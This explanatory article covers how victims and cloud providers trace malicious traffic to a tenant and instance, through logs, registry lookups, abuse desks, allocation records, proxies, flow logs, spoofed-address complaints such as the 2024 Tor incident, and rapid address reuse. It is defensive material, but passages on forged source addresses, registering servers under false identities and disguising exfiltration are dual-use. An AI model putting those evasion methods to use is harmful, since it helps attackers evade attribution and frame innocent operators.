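# Tracing malicious internet traffic back to a cloud customer

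## What a victim sees and what the cloud provider knows

Tracing malicious internet traffic to a cloud customer generally requires records from both the victim and the cloud provider. The victim's record of the traffic usually shows the address it came from. The provider's records show which customer account and rented machine were using that address at the time.

A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google, rents out computing resources over the internet. Cloud providers are part of the wider hosting industry, which *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (Noroozian, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) describes as supplying the servers on which customers offer content or services online. A tenant is a customer account that rents from a cloud provider. An instance is something the tenant runs there, which can be a virtual machine (software that behaves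 like a complete computer, with many of them on one physical server), a container (a lighter package around one application) or a function (a piece of code that the provider runs on demand). A tenant may keep a single instance running for years, or start a thousand and delete them within hours.

Attackers also rent cloud servers. MITRE ATT&CK's *Acquire Infrastructure* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists 26 groups and campaigns under the heading of virtual private servers, a common name for rented virtual machines. One of them is an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. According to the entry, these servers appeal to attackers because they are quick to set up and drop, they are hard to tie to a person, and other networks tend to trust traffic from a well-known provider.

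### Addresses, names and networks

Data cross the internet in packets, which Clark and Landau (2011), in *Untangling Attribution*, call the network's fundamental unit of communication. Each packet carries the IP addresses of its sender and destination. An IP address is a number that identifies a machine's connection to the network. In IPv4, the older and still common version, people write it as four numbers from 0 to 255. The address gets a packet to the right machine, and a second number, the port, gets it to the right program or connection on that machine. A web server normally accepts connections on port 443. The visitor's machine picks a source port, usually a new one for each connection.

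A domain is a readable name that software looks up to get a server's current address. Whoever controls the domain can point it at a different server at any time, so the same domain can lead to one provider on Monday and another on Tuesday.

Companies obtain addresses in blocks. The notation 203.0.113.0/24, for example, covers the 256 addresses that share those first 24 bits. One or more blocks under a common administration form an autonomous system, one of the networks that make up the internet. *Guidelines for creation, selection, and registration of an Autonomous System (AS)* (Hawkinson and Bates, 1996) defines the term more strictly, as a connected group of blocks with a single, clearly defined routing policy, meaning one set of rules for exchanging traffic with neighbouring networks. Each autonomous system has a unique number. An autonomous system often corresponds to one cloud provider,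 but a provider may hold several numbers, and a reseller's customers may be inside a network that bears another company's name.

An attacker uses a command-and-control (C2) server to direct machines that he has already compromised. One typical use, mentioned in AWS's *GuardDuty EC2 finding types* (the list of alarms in the company's threat-detection service), is to order the machines to begin a denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. The compromised machine inside the victim's network opens the connection to the C2 server, so the victim's records show the rented server as the destination rather than the source.

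### One line in a log

Suppose that a company's web server has recorded this:

`2026-09-14 03:12:07 UTC | from 203.0.113.45, port 51644 | to 198.51.100.7, port 443 | POST /login`

The line is invented, and both addresses come from blocks that the IETF, the internet's main standards body, reserves for examples in *IPv4 Address Blocks Reserved for Documentation*. It shows that at 03:12:07 a machine using the address 203.0.113.45 connected from its port 51644 and submitted something to the login page. The source address is probably genuine, because a web request gets through only after the two sides have exchanged packets, and a sender who put someone else's address on the packets would not have received the replies.

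The line doesn't contain a name, a customer number or even a country. Finding the country would settle little, because attackers can use servers in another one. According to MITRE ATT&CK, the espionage group HAFNIUM, which Microsoft ties to China, has worked from leased servers in the United States. The line also doesn't show how many machines use the address. Network address translation lets many machines share one public address, and M3AAWG's *NAT Best Practices*, guidance from an industry group against online abuse, points out that logs elsewhere on the internet then contain only the translator's public address and port.

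On its own, the log line doesn't show an attack either. Somebody who mistyped a web address and then tried to log in would leave the same trace. But a few hundred such lines within a minute would look like a program guessing passwords. AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs* therefore ask for log extracts that show the intensity and duration of the activity.

The time and the source port are the fields a victim is most likely to neglect. In *Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers*, Durand, Gashinsky and colleagues (2011) recommend that servers record both, with the time accurate to the second. They prefer universal time (UTC) to local time because the time zone can get lost when a report is passed on. They wanted the port recorded because IPv4 addresses were running short. An address had been enough to identify a subscriber, but the central pool ran out in February 2011, and they expected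 providers to put several customers behind one address.

In a cloud, the time of the traffic matters even when customers don't share an address. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance IP addressing*, the manual for its virtual-machine service, explains that an ordinary public address comes from a common pool and returns to it when the customer stops the virtual machine. A customer who wants a permanent address has to request one. So if a victim reports traffic at 03:12 without giving the time zone, the report could be read as referring to an hour when a different customer had the address.

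### The five links of a trace

A full trace from this log line has five links: the observation, the network owner, the abuse desk, the allocation record, and finally the tenant and its instance.

The observation depends on what the victim's server logs. If the server doesn't log the source port, nobody can recover it afterwards.

Anyone can look up a network's owner through RDAP, the successor to WHOIS, because the regional registries that hand out address blocks publish who holds each one. Hawkinson and Bates note that the ownership of autonomous systems is also public. For EC2, the record at ARIN, the registry for North America, lists a contact called "Amazon EC2 Abuse" but does not name the tenant. It also includes a notice that the activity comes from "a dynamic hosting environment" and a list of what Amazon wants in a report: the source and destination addresses, the destination port,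 an accurate time with its zone, a short log extract and the reporter's contact details.

The abuse desk is the provider's team that receives abuse reports, or notices that somebody is using one of the provider's addresses to do harm. It is the first place where the victim's evidence and the provider's come together. AWS calls its team Trust & Safety and accepts reports from anyone, customer or not. It asks for more details than the registry record lists, including the source port. Google tells people who report one of its virtual machines that the source address, the time and the time zone are critical to its investigation.

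The abuse desk next needs the allocation record, the provider's internal history of which instance held which address and during what period. AWS describes its use of such records only in general terms. Its *Abuse notice FAQs*, written for tenants who have received a complaint, say that the team weighs several factors, including the address that was active at the time of the reported activity. A tenant who thinks AWS has identified the wrong customer can object, so the company evidently allows for mistakes in this step.

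The provider can use the allocation record to find the tenant and the instance. It has the tenant's account and contact addresses, and it knows what can be seen of the instance from outside, but the tenant has to find out much of what happened inside it. As Noroozian and colleagues explain, a customer who rents a whole physical machine controls all the software on it, and a customer with a virtual private server controls most of it. The provider may therefore have to ask the tenant which program opened the connection and who had logged in beforehand.

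An outsider working alone can trace an address only to the network's owner. Registries record who holds each block of addresses, but not when an address within a block moves from one customer's instance to another's. The provider has that information but keeps it private. AWS says it does not tell people who report abuse which customer was responsible. They get an automatic confirmation, perhaps some questions, and a message when its team has resolved the case.

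According to MITRE ATT&CK, researchers who scan the internet can sometimes recognise an attacker's server by the services it offers, its certificates or how it sets up encrypted connections. Such a scan can show that an address hosts known C2 software, but it doesn't reveal whose account pays for the server.

### Four questions inside "who did it?"

A victim who asks who did it is asking four questions: which provider rented out the machine, which tenant rented it, which of the tenant's instances sent the traffic, and which person or organisation, called the operator, actually controlled what that instance did. People don't usually separate these questions in everyday speech, and confusing the tenant with the operator does little harm when an attacker rents a server for himself.

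It does harm when, for example, an intruder breaks into the one virtual machine a bakery rents for its web shop, because the bakery forgot to install a security update. He leaves the shop running and uses the machine at night to guess passwords on other companies' websites. The log line above records one of his attempts.

| Question | If the attacker rents a server | If the attacker breaks into the bakery's server |
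|---|---|---|
| Which provider? | The company that rents to him | The company that rents to the bakery |
| Which tenant? | His own account, perhaps under a false name | The bakery's account |
| Which instance? | A machine set up for the attack | The machine with the web shop |
| Which operator? | The attacker | The attacker |

In the bakery's case, the trace can succeed at every step and still lead to someone who didn't attack anyone. The records accurately show who rented the machine, but the victim wants to know who was using it.

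Noroozian and colleagues write that much of the criminal activity on hosting networks runs on compromised servers of legitimate customers, and some of it on servers that criminals rent themselves. They state this as background and give no percentages, so it is better read as the judgement of people who work with abuse data than as a measurement. AWS's advice, *Securing compromised EC2 instances implicated in abuse reports*, likewise assumes a customer whose machine an intruder has entered, or who has left it badly configured or without updates.

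State-backed groups also use this method. MITRE ATT&CK's *Compromise Infrastructure* (2020) describes how attackers take over other people's servers instead of buying their own. Its three examples involving virtual private servers include Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that passed its C2 traffic through compromised machines, and Turla, a Russian espionage group that has used servers belonging to Iranian hackers it had compromised. An investigator who traced Turla's traffic to the tenant would have found the Iranian hackers and had good reason to stop looking, even though Turla was responsible.

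The operator can differ from the tenant even without a break-in, for example when the tenant runs a service for its own customers and one of them misuses it. AWS holds the tenant responsible for what these end users do, so the tenant has to deal with the complaint even though someone else sent the traffic.

To trace the attack from the bakery to the intruder, someone has to start again from the bakery's logs. The intruder also connected from some address, which may belong to another compromised machine in another country and with another provider. Such multi-stage attacks across several jurisdictions are part of why Clark and Landau think it would be a mistake to rebuild the internet so that every packet can be traced to a person. They do consider the IP address a reasonable starting point in simpler cases, where one computer engages another directly.

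Naming the operator usually takes more than network records. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* lists human intelligence, intercepted communications, history and geopolitics as sources alongside technical forensics, and argues that some uncertainty remains in every such judgement. It adds that an attacker can never be fully sure of staying hidden.

### Stopping an instance without knowing the operator

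Much of this difficulty disappears if the aim is only to stop the traffic. Somebody still has to find the provider and the right instance. In the bakery's case, either the provider or the bakery can then shut the machine down without knowing who the intruder is, or even whether there is one.

AWS tells tenants to stop or isolate the affected instance immediately, then investigate what caused the activity. Isolating an instance means placing it behind rules that block its traffic in both directions. Outbound rules alone don't cut off replies on an inbound connection that is already open, so an intruder who is logged in at the time might stay connected. For full containment, AWS advises tenants to consider stopping the instance as well.

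If the tenant can't or won't act, the provider can. AWS describes suspension as rare and says it tries to disable only the specific resource involved. To do that, a provider has to know which instance is involved as well as which tenant. If it knew only the account, it would have to either leave the traffic alone or cut off everything the customer runs, which is one web shop for the bakery but could be thousands of machines for a large company.

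The intruder loses one server. If he has others, or an hour to rent one, he can continue from a new address, which will then appear in the victim's logs.

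## Finding the right provider from an address, domain or traffic record

Before victims can report an attack, they have to work out which company to contact. They may start from an address, a domain or a traffic record, and each can lead to the wrong company.

### Starting from an address

Each of the five regional registries answers RDAP queries about its own address blocks. A query for 203.0.113.45, the address in the invented log line, would return the smallest registered block that contains it, the organisation that holds that block and usually a contact for abuse reports.

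The holder of an address block doesn't always run the network the block is on. To find the network's operator, a victim can look up which autonomous system announces the block. Networks announce which blocks they can reach to neighbouring networks, and traffic follows these announcements. If the same cloud provider holds and announces the block, the victim has probably found the right company. If the holder and the announcing network differ, somebody may have leased, resold or moved the block.

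Comparing the names is difficult. Noroozian and colleagues found the Dutch provider Leaseweb in ownership data under several names, one of which looked like the name of a single server. They also note that an autonomous system may carry traffic for address blocks that belong to other networks.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also publish lists of their addresses. For each block, AWS gives the region, the group of data-centre zones that announces it, and the service that uses it, but not the customer. For example, one entry covers all 262,144 addresses in 23.20.0.0/14 and gives the region as us-east-1 and the service as AMAZON.

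These lists can help separate a provider's own machines from those it rents out, which registry records often can't do. *QUIC-Exfil* (2025), a paper on hiding stolen data in ordinary-looking traffic, points out that the records name Google LLC both for YouTube's servers and for a server that an attacker rents on Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Outbound IP addresses* tells administrators to find the addresses of Google's own services by taking the list of all ranges Google makes available on the internet and subtracting the list of ranges for cloud customers' resources.

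Amazon's list is harder to interpret. A block can appear under both EC2 and S3, the storage service, even though only S3 uses it. AWS also warns that some of its other services run in EC2's address space, so an address marked EC2 may not be a customer's virtual machine.

The lists also change, so checking a March attack against September's list may give the wrong answer. Microsoft's *Azure IP Ranges and Service Tags* (2026) comes out weekly, and Microsoft waits at least a week before it uses a new range. AWS tells users who want a history to save each version themselves. An address missing from Amazon's list doesn't rule Amazon out, because the list omits the ranges of some services and the address blocks that customers bring with them.

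### Blocks that customers own, lease or resell

Customers who bring their own blocks of IP addresses to AWS keep ownership of them while Amazon announces them on the internet, according to AWS's *Selections tagged with Bring your own IP addresses (BYOIP)*. They can attach the addresses to virtual machines or to NAT gateways, which let several machines share an address. *Amazon VPC IPAM now supports BYOIP for IPs registered with any Internet Registry* (2024) reports that AWS extended VPC IPAM, one of its tools for bringing in addresses, to blocks from every registry.

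RDAP returns the customer's name for such a block, so a victim who checks only RDAP might never learn that the machine is in Amazon's data centre. The autonomous system that announces the block would show this. This is also one of the few cases in which a public record may name the tenant, though the holder could have leased the block to somebody else.

Resellers make the provider harder to identify. A hosting company can assign part of an address block, called a sub-allocation, to a customer who then rents out servers under another name. Whether the registry has a record of the sub-allocation depends largely on the hosting company.

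In *Under the Shadow of Sunshine*, a study of bulletproof hosting, which keeps criminal customers online despite complaints, Alrwais, Liao and colleagues tested how closely providers check their resellers. They applied to ColoCrossing and Voxility with a false name and address and a working phone number. One company checked the number by text message, and the other made a phone call that was mostly a sales pitch. Within days the researchers had a server and eight IP addresses in the United States for $79 a month, and a server and sixteen IP addresses in Europe for $215.

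Both blocks then appeared in the registries as sub-allocations. The American record marked the block as "reallocated" and linked it to an organisation record for the researchers' made-up business. If the researchers had been attackers, a victim who looked up the address would have found that business and might have sent the complaint there. The researchers add that many cheaper providers leave abuse complaints largely to their resellers, so even a complaint to the parent company could reach the attacker.

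They also measured how common sub-allocations were among addresses with a bad reputation. They took about 30,000 addresses that a commercial blocklist had listed between 10 and 12 July 2016 and looked up their blocks. Only 19.7% were in blocks that the service provider held and managed directly. The other 80.3% were in sub-allocations, and clients of the provider owned and managed 43% of those. The registry had no separate contact details for the rest, so a lookup would have led to the parent company.

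Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, in *Tickets to Hide*, repeat these figures but attribute the blocklist to Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, and round the 43% up to half. The original paper did use a Spamhaus list, but for a separate check on 95 blocks.

The 80.3% suggests that in 2016 a victim who looked up a blocklisted address would often have found more than one layer of ownership. It doesn't show that sub-allocated blocks attract more abuse, since that depends on how much of the internet is sub-allocated. The providers at the top were mostly ordinary companies. Only 50 of the 30,000 addresses were in autonomous systems that Alrwais and colleagues classed as bulletproof.

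According to Intel 471's *A new era of bulletproof hosting providers emerge*, criminals now typically rent disposable virtual servers and rotate their addresses. A lookup then usually finds only the large provider, which makes it easier to know where to send the report but hides any reseller between the provider and the customer.

When the registry shows a small address block inside a larger one, it seems sensible to write to the contacts for both. If the small block belongs to the attacker, the company that holds the larger block may still act. The victim should also save the registry record on the day of the attack, because Alrwais and colleagues found that about 10% of records changed each month.

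### Starting from a domain

A domain leads to a hosting provider, which runs the server, and a registrar, through which somebody registered the name. The two are often different companies.

To find the hosting provider from a domain, the victim resolves the domain to its current address and then proceeds as in the previous case. This gives the wrong provider if the domain has moved to another one since the attack. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Spam Activity in Hosting Networks (ASNs)* avoids this problem by using the address each spam domain resolved to when the spam was detected. A victim whose systems logged only the domain name needs historical records of the domain's addresses to do the same.

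Such records come from passive DNS, in which sensors around the internet collect the answers to other people's domain lookups. In the database that Alrwais and colleagues used, each entry gave a domain, an answer such as an address, the number of lookups, and the first and last time a sensor recorded that answer. If the attack falls between those two times, the domain probably pointed to that address during the attack. But a domain can switch to another address and back between those times, and sensors can miss a domain that only a few machines looked up.

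The registrar is easier to find. On 28 January 2025, ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, replaced WHOIS with RDAP as the definitive source of registration data for generic domains such as .com (ICANN, 2025). Mondaq's *From WhoIs to RDAP* explains that the name of the person who registered the domain is usually missing because ICANN's technical guide calls for withholding it in most cases, though it sometimes appears.

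A single registrar can also appear under several names. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Commission, found fourteen registrar names in its data that all belonged to GoDaddy. It also recommended that the registries for country domains such as .nl provide full registration data through RDAP, as those for generic domains already did.

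Whether to involve the registrar depends on who registered the domain. If an attacker did, Bayer and colleagues recommend reporting it to both the registrar and the hosting provider, because action by only one leaves part of the attacker's infrastructure in place. If an intruder has broken into a legitimate business's website, they recommend contacting the site's operator first, then the hosting provider. Suspending the domain at the registrar would cut the business off from its customers.

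In data from the second quarter of 2021, about 25% of phishing domains and 41% of domains that spread malware probably belonged to legitimate owners. Nearly all command-and-control (C2) domains belonged to the attackers. A registrar can therefore usually disable a C2 domain without harming a legitimate owner, but the server behind it will keep running.

Phishers also like free services that give each user a name under a shared domain, such as blogspot.com. The registration record then describes the company that owns the domain, and the victim has to report the page to that company.

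### Behind a reverse proxy

A reverse proxy is a server that receives requests for a website and passes them to the machine that hosts it. Companies use proxies such as Cloudflare to speed up their sites and absorb attacks. A domain behind Cloudflare resolves to Cloudflare's address, so neither RDAP nor the announcing autonomous system shows who runs the hosting server. Noroozian and colleagues list this among the reasons abuse data can point to the wrong company.

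Cloudflare accepts abuse reports from anyone. According to Cloudflare's *Submit abuse reports*, it forwards them to the domain's owner or to the abuse contact on the customer's account. If the customer hasn't given a contact or doesn't monitor it, Cloudflare sends the reports to the hosting provider. It asks customers to answer within 24 hours and may block the content or suspend its services if they don't.

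Notifying a website's owner through Cloudflare works well when the owner is, for example, a bakery whose site has been compromised, since the bakery probably wants to know. But if an attacker registered the domain, the notice warns him, and if he answers Cloudflare's messages, the hosting provider may not hear of the complaint. It is therefore worth trying to find the hosting provider independently.

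Suppose that a company finds malware on one of its machines and sees that at 03:20 UTC on 14 September the machine connected to the invented domain `sync-status.example`, at the address 198.51.100.20. RDAP shows that Cloudflare holds the address. The company reports the domain to Cloudflare with the time and a log extract, and then looks up the domain's history:

`sync-status.example | 192.0.2.77 | first seen 2 September | last seen 5 September`

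`sync-status.example | 198.51.100.20 | first seen 5 September | last seen 14 September`

The attacker seems to have set up the server three days before putting it behind the proxy. RDAP lists 192.0.2.77 in a block of eight addresses, 192.0.2.72/29, reallocated to a firm called Northgate Servers. A hosting company holds and announces the larger block, 192.0.2.0/24. Northgate could be an honest reseller or the attacker.

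The old address was last seen nine days before the attack, so the attacker may have moved to another server since then, and someone else may now be renting the old one. An investigator can test this by connecting to 192.0.2.77 and requesting the domain by name. If the server responds with the same certificate and content as the site behind the proxy, it is very likely still the host. If it doesn't, the site may have moved, or its owner may have set the server to accept connections only from Cloudflare.

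In this case the match is good. The company sends the hosting company and Northgate both addresses, the time of the attack and an explanation of how it got from one address to the other. Without the explanation, the hosting company would see a complaint about a Cloudflare address and might reasonably reply that it was not responsible for that address. The company also writes to the registrar, because the domain seems to have no legitimate use.

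Hosting companies do receive the abuse reports that Cloudflare forwards. Bijmans and colleagues found folders for particular senders of reports, including Cloudflare, in abuse mailboxes that Dutch investigators had seized from a hosting company in 2020.

### Starting from a flow record

A flow log records connections but not their content. Each line usually has two addresses, two ports, a time and the amount of data sent. An investigator has to decide which address is suspicious before looking anything up.

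Port numbers help show which side opened a connection. If one side uses port 443 and the other uses port 49822, the side using 49822 probably opened the connection, because 443 is a web server's port. When somebody guesses passwords, the suspect is the side that opened the connection, but when malware contacts a command-and-control (C2) server, the suspect is the side that received it. The volume of traffic may also help, although a gigabyte sent to an unknown server in the middle of the night could be either stolen data or a backup.

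People often misread the "source" column in flow logs. Many flow logs have one line for each direction of a connection, so a server's replies appear with the server as the source. Someone who assumes that every source is an attacker could report a machine that had only answered a request.

QUIC, a newer protocol that carries much web traffic, also lets a server redirect a visitor's machine to a different address mid-connection. *QUIC-Exfil* describes malware that imitates this move, so that a connection that began with google.com seems to continue normally while the data go to the attacker's server. If that server is on Google Cloud, its registry record also lists Google. The paper suggests checking the new address against the published list of customer ranges, which can show that a supposed Google service is a rented machine.

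### Forged source addresses

All of this works only if the source address in the record is genuine. The sender of a packet fills in that address, and can use someone else's if the sender's network doesn't check outgoing traffic.

Faking the source address of a completed TCP connection is very hard. TCP, the protocol beneath most web and login traffic, opens each connection with three packets. The first, called a SYN, requests a connection. The receiver sends a SYN-ACK to the SYN's source address and includes a 32-bit number that outsiders shouldn't be able to predict. The sender must reply with a third packet containing that number plus one. A sender who used a false address never sees the number, because the SYN-ACK goes to the address's real user. A blind guess would work about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

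A login attempt or a web request requires a completed connection, which is good evidence that the sender could receive traffic at the source address. An attacker can sometimes complete a connection from an address that isn't theirs, by reading the traffic on its way or by getting other networks to route the address block to them.

A lone SYN only requests a connection, and anyone could have sent it with a forged source address. The same is true of a lone packet in UDP, a simpler protocol that has no opening exchange and can carry a whole message in one packet. A longer UDP conversation is better evidence if each side's messages depend on what the other has just sent. QUIC, which runs on UDP, has its own opening exchange partly to guard against forged addresses.

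An attacker using a forged address can't normally log in or steal anything, because the replies go elsewhere, but can still flood a target with packets or get somebody else into trouble.

In autumn 2024, an unknown attacker sent SYN packets with forged source addresses belonging to Tor, a network of volunteers' servers, called relays, that pass traffic along to hide where it came from. Some of the addresses belonged to relays and others to Tor's directory authorities, the servers that maintain the list of relays. The recipients' systems then sent automated complaints to hosting companies such as OVH and Hetzner. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), the Tor Project's own account, dates the first complaints to 20 October. They accused the directory authorities of scanning other people's machines.

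The attacker seems to have picked recipients who were likely to complain. According to Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship attack against the Tor network* (2024), the attacker targeted networks with intrusion detection and honeypots, machines set up only to attract attackers. The forged packets went to port 22, the usual port for SSH, a remote-login service. Most of the accused relays weren't sending any SSH traffic. They were also non-exit relays, which pass traffic only within Tor and have no reason to contact outside login servers.

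Osservatorio Nessuno writes that the complaints reported many failed SSH logins. Forged SYN packets alone can't cause failed logins, because nobody can try a password before the connection is complete. Either some complaints described a connection request as a login attempt, or there was other traffic that the Tor Project's account doesn't mention. A hosting company that had asked for evidence of a completed connection could have dismissed a complaint based on SYN packets alone.

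CyberInsider's *Tor relays targeted in IP spoofing campaign causing widespread disruptions* reports that relay operators, including Pierre Bourdon, saw small numbers of unsolicited SYN-ACK and RST packets in their relays' traffic (an RST refuses a connection). These were presumably replies from the scanned machines, which went to the relays because the forged packets listed the relays' addresses as their source. A hosting company could have checked its own flow logs for the same pattern by looking for replies that arrived without a matching outgoing SYN.

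Some companies acted on the complaints anyway. SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network* says that the attack tried to get relays onto blocklists and that some relays went offline. The Tor community, with help from the security company GreyNoise and others, found the source of the forged packets and got it shut down on 7 November. gus says the effect on the network was limited and Tor's users noticed nothing, but some operators still had to get their hosting accounts back.

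A reply to Gus in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* warned relay operators to expect complaints for several more days after the packets stopped, while hosting companies worked through the backlog. It advised them to check the time in each complaint before worrying about a new attack.

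## Finding the account and machine behind an address at a given time

Once a victim's report reaches the right provider, the provider has to find out which tenant had the address at the time of the traffic. A different tenant may have it now.

The factors AWS considers include "the IP address that was active when the reported activity occurred". For complaints about content, such as a phishing page, the relevant time is when the content became public.

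### Searching by address and time

A provider needs a record of every period in which a machine held an address. Each record must contain the address, the tenant, the instance, and the period's start and end times. Given an address and a time, the provider looks up the record for that address whose period includes that time.

AWS's statement implies a search of this kind, but the details are an inference. In outline, it could work like this:

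```
find_holders(address, time, margin):
    matches = empty list
    for each record with this address:
        if record.start <= time + margin
           and (record.end is empty or record.end > time - margin):
            add record.tenant and record.instance to matches
    return matches
```

The margin is how far off the reported time might be. An empty end time means the machine still has the address. With a margin of zero, the search returns at most one tenant, as long as the provider gives each address to only one tenant at a time. With a wide margin, it may return several, and someone then has to choose among them.

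Suppose that the provider has these records for 203.0.113.45, the address in the invented log line:

| Tenant | Instance | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Web shop | 2 September, 07:10 | 14 September, 03:40 |
| Software firm | Test server | 14 September, 04:25 | 14 September, 06:05 |
| Travel agency | Booking site | 14 September, 07:20 | (still in use) |

The victim's log shows a login attempt on 14 September at 03:12:07 UTC. A search for the address at that time returns the bakery, whose server the intruder was using. Half an hour after the attempt, the bakery stops its virtual machine to switch to a larger one, and the address goes back into the pool.

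Suppose the victim's server in Berlin logs local time, which in September is two hours ahead of UTC. The report gives the time as 05:12:07 without a time zone, the provider reads this as UTC, and the search returns the software firm. If the provider had checked only who held the address that afternoon, it would have written to the travel agency.

For reports about several addresses, AWS asks for a CSV file with the times in ISO format. This format can include the difference from UTC, so the provider would have found the bakery if the report had given the time as `2026-09-14T05:12:07+02:00`.

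### From the public address to the physical machine

There are more steps between an address and a machine than the table shows. In *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale*, Pauley, Domico and colleagues (2025) explain that cloud providers generally give a server a private address and use network address translation (NAT) to connect a public address to it. A provider can change the server's public address without changing anything on the server. This also gives the provider a central view of its addresses and prevents tenants from forging them.

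The server's logs will therefore usually show its private address. If a provider tells the bakery only that an attack came from 203.0.113.45, the bakery may not find that address anywhere on its server.

Google and Microsoft have both published descriptions of the software that makes these connections. *Andromeda* (Dalton, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) describes Google's. Its control plane, the central software that configures the network, records each virtual machine's private and external addresses and the physical server it currently runs on. Each physical server has a virtual switch, a program that handles the traffic of all its virtual machines. When a customer creates a virtual machine, another program on the server connects each of the machine's network interfaces to a separate port on the switch and updates the central record of these ports.

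Google can therefore trace an external address currently in use to its virtual machine, and from there to the port and the physical server.

*VFP* (Firestone, 2017) describes Microsoft's similar system, a virtual switch that by then ran on more than a million of the company's physical servers. Each virtual network interface connects to a port, which holds all the rules for its traffic. A directory translates the address a customer uses inside its own virtual network into a physical address in Microsoft's data centres. The virtual switch also performs some NAT, including the NAT that Microsoft's load balancer needs.

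Of these links, the one to the physical server is the easiest to get wrong. Google moves running virtual machines between physical servers for maintenance and upgrades, sometimes to a different cluster. Dalton and colleagues report that the virtual machine pauses for a median of 65 milliseconds during a move and keeps its network connections. The old server forwards any packets that still arrive there. An hour-long attack could therefore come from two physical servers while the tenant, instance and public address stay the same.

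This makes the instance a better search target than the physical server. To stop the instance, a provider needs to know where it is running now, but to examine what a physical server recorded during the attack, the provider needs to know where the instance was running at the time.

The two papers document the current mapping, which a network needs to deliver packets. Delivery doesn't require past mappings, but it seems fairly safe to infer that the companies also keep a searchable history of them. AWS says that it considers who had the address when the activity occurred. Pauley and colleagues report that AWS tags released addresses with their previous tenant, who can reclaim them if nobody else has taken them. Providers that charge for running time also have to record when each machine started and stopped. It is much harder to infer how long a provider keeps such records, and a search will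 find nothing once the provider has deleted them.

If tenants can't forge addresses, any traffic that left the provider's network from 203.0.113.45 came from the machine that held that address. Somebody on another network could still have forged the address, as in the attack on Tor. The provider can rule this out if it has a record of the traffic leaving its network. Firestone mentions counting each machine's traffic by destination for billing. Those counts would help only if the provider saved them in enough detail to separate one night's traffic from another's.

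### A lookup in one company's own records

Bijmans and colleagues' study of a Dutch hosting company shows how such a lookup works with real records. The investigators who seized the company's abuse mailboxes in the 2020 raid had also copied its customer database. To learn which abuse reports the company had acted on, the researchers had to determine which client was using each reported address. The reports covered nine years, and no single table held the full history of addresses, so the researchers combined several tables, starting with the ones they trusted most.

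They first checked the company's table of current assignments, which had 8,407 rows at the time of the raid. The company deleted a row whenever an assignment ended, and gaps in the numbering show that 23,468 rows were missing.

If the researchers couldn't find an answer in the current assignments, they searched the company's device history. This log recorded 488,516 changes, such as a power failure or a new client taking over a server, with the device's state before and after each one. The company only added to the log, so old clients remained in it.

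The researchers' last resort was the table of contracts for virtual private servers, which they considered the least reliable source. The contracts identified the client but not the date the client gave up the address.

About 87% of the reports contained one of the company's IPv4 addresses, and the researchers could link 99.7% of those to a client. The company notified clients about only a small share of the reports, although it could nearly always have identified the client.

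According to the paper, 493 reports contained a valid address but could not be traced to a client, for unknown reasons. This doesn't quite match the 99.7%, which would leave over 3,000 failures among more than a million reports, but failures were rare by either count.

The 99.7% measures how often the search found any client, not how often it found the right one. The researchers searched by the time the report arrived rather than the time of the abuse, so if a client left in between, the search could return the next client to use the address. This was probably rare at a company whose clients rented by the month, but the same method would cause many more mistakes in a cloud where addresses are reassigned within hours.

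The company was also an easy case in other ways. It had 2,023 devices, mostly in its own data centre, and many of its clients rented a whole physical server. Such a server doesn't move to other hardware while running, and the company's records gave its location in the building. By comparison, Pauley and colleagues count 16 million addresses in AWS's largest region, 3.3 million in Microsoft's and 2.8 million in Google's. They estimate that the largest regions can reassign up to a few thousand addresses per second.

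A large provider may well have better records, because software assigns the addresses and can record each change as it happens. The number of records shouldn't be an obstacle. In one of Pauley and colleagues' simulations, a pool of 10 million addresses produced 220 million assignments in 100 days, which an ordinary database can handle. But frequent reassignment leaves less room for error in the reported time.

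### How quickly addresses change hands

According to Pauley and colleagues, AWS assigns free addresses more or less at random, but waits 30 minutes before giving a released address to anyone else. They also cite studies in which Microsoft's and Google's clouds appeared to assign addresses at random.

An earlier study, *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022), shows how many addresses one customer can go through. The researchers built an internet telescope, a set of servers that record incoming traffic, in AWS's us-east-1 region. Over 101 days starting in March 2021, they started more than 3 million servers and received 1.5 million different addresses, or 56% of the available pool. DScope, a later telescope that also runs on AWS, releases each address after 10 minutes.

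In APNIC's *Be careful where you point to* (2019), researchers took ten addresses from a major cloud provider and kept exchanging them for new ones, at no more than two per second. Going through an entire zone's pool usually took about a day, and never more than two weeks. The experiment cost less than $50.

None of these projects measured how long an ordinary tenant keeps an address, because the researchers were collecting as many addresses as they could. But an attacker could do the same. If someone had reported one of the telescope's addresses an hour after the traffic, a provider that looked up the current holder would have found either no tenant or an unrelated one.

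Address reuse can mislead a provider even when it has the exact time. The 2021 telescope received over 5 million messages from cloud services, many containing sensitive data such as financial transactions, because other people's systems still had an earlier tenant's address in their settings. The researchers also found 5,446 domains they could have exploited in this way. *Cloud Squatting*, Pauley and McDaniel's plain-language account of the work, gives the example of a mobile app with an address written into its code.

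Malware can contain a hardcoded address too. If an attacker gives up a command-and-control (C2) server, infected machines may keep contacting the old address, and their owners' flow logs will show connections to whoever has it now. The lookup will correctly return the new tenant, who has only rented a server. Before accusing that tenant, the provider should check whether the instance answered the infected machines as a C2 server would, or when the tenant first got the address.

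Addresses that a tenant has reserved or brought to the provider don't pass between tenants like this. *Cloud Squatting* adds that IPv6 addresses are so plentiful that providers never need to reuse them. An investigator who has the wrong time for a reserved address is unlikely to identify the wrong account, but can still identify the wrong instance if the tenant has moved the address between its machines.

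Providers could also reduce the problem by changing how they assign addresses. Pauley and colleagues simulated one proposal, which is to offer tenants the addresses they held before. This is meant to stop attackers from collecting other tenants' traffic, but it should also help with tracing, because successive holders of an address would more often be the same tenant. Their own proposal goes further by steering tenants who give up addresses quickly towards addresses that others have also held only briefly. Large providers had not adopted it when the paper appeared. It might also make tracing mistakes more awkward, since Pauley and colleagues expect new customers to receive more of the addresses that attackers have just used.

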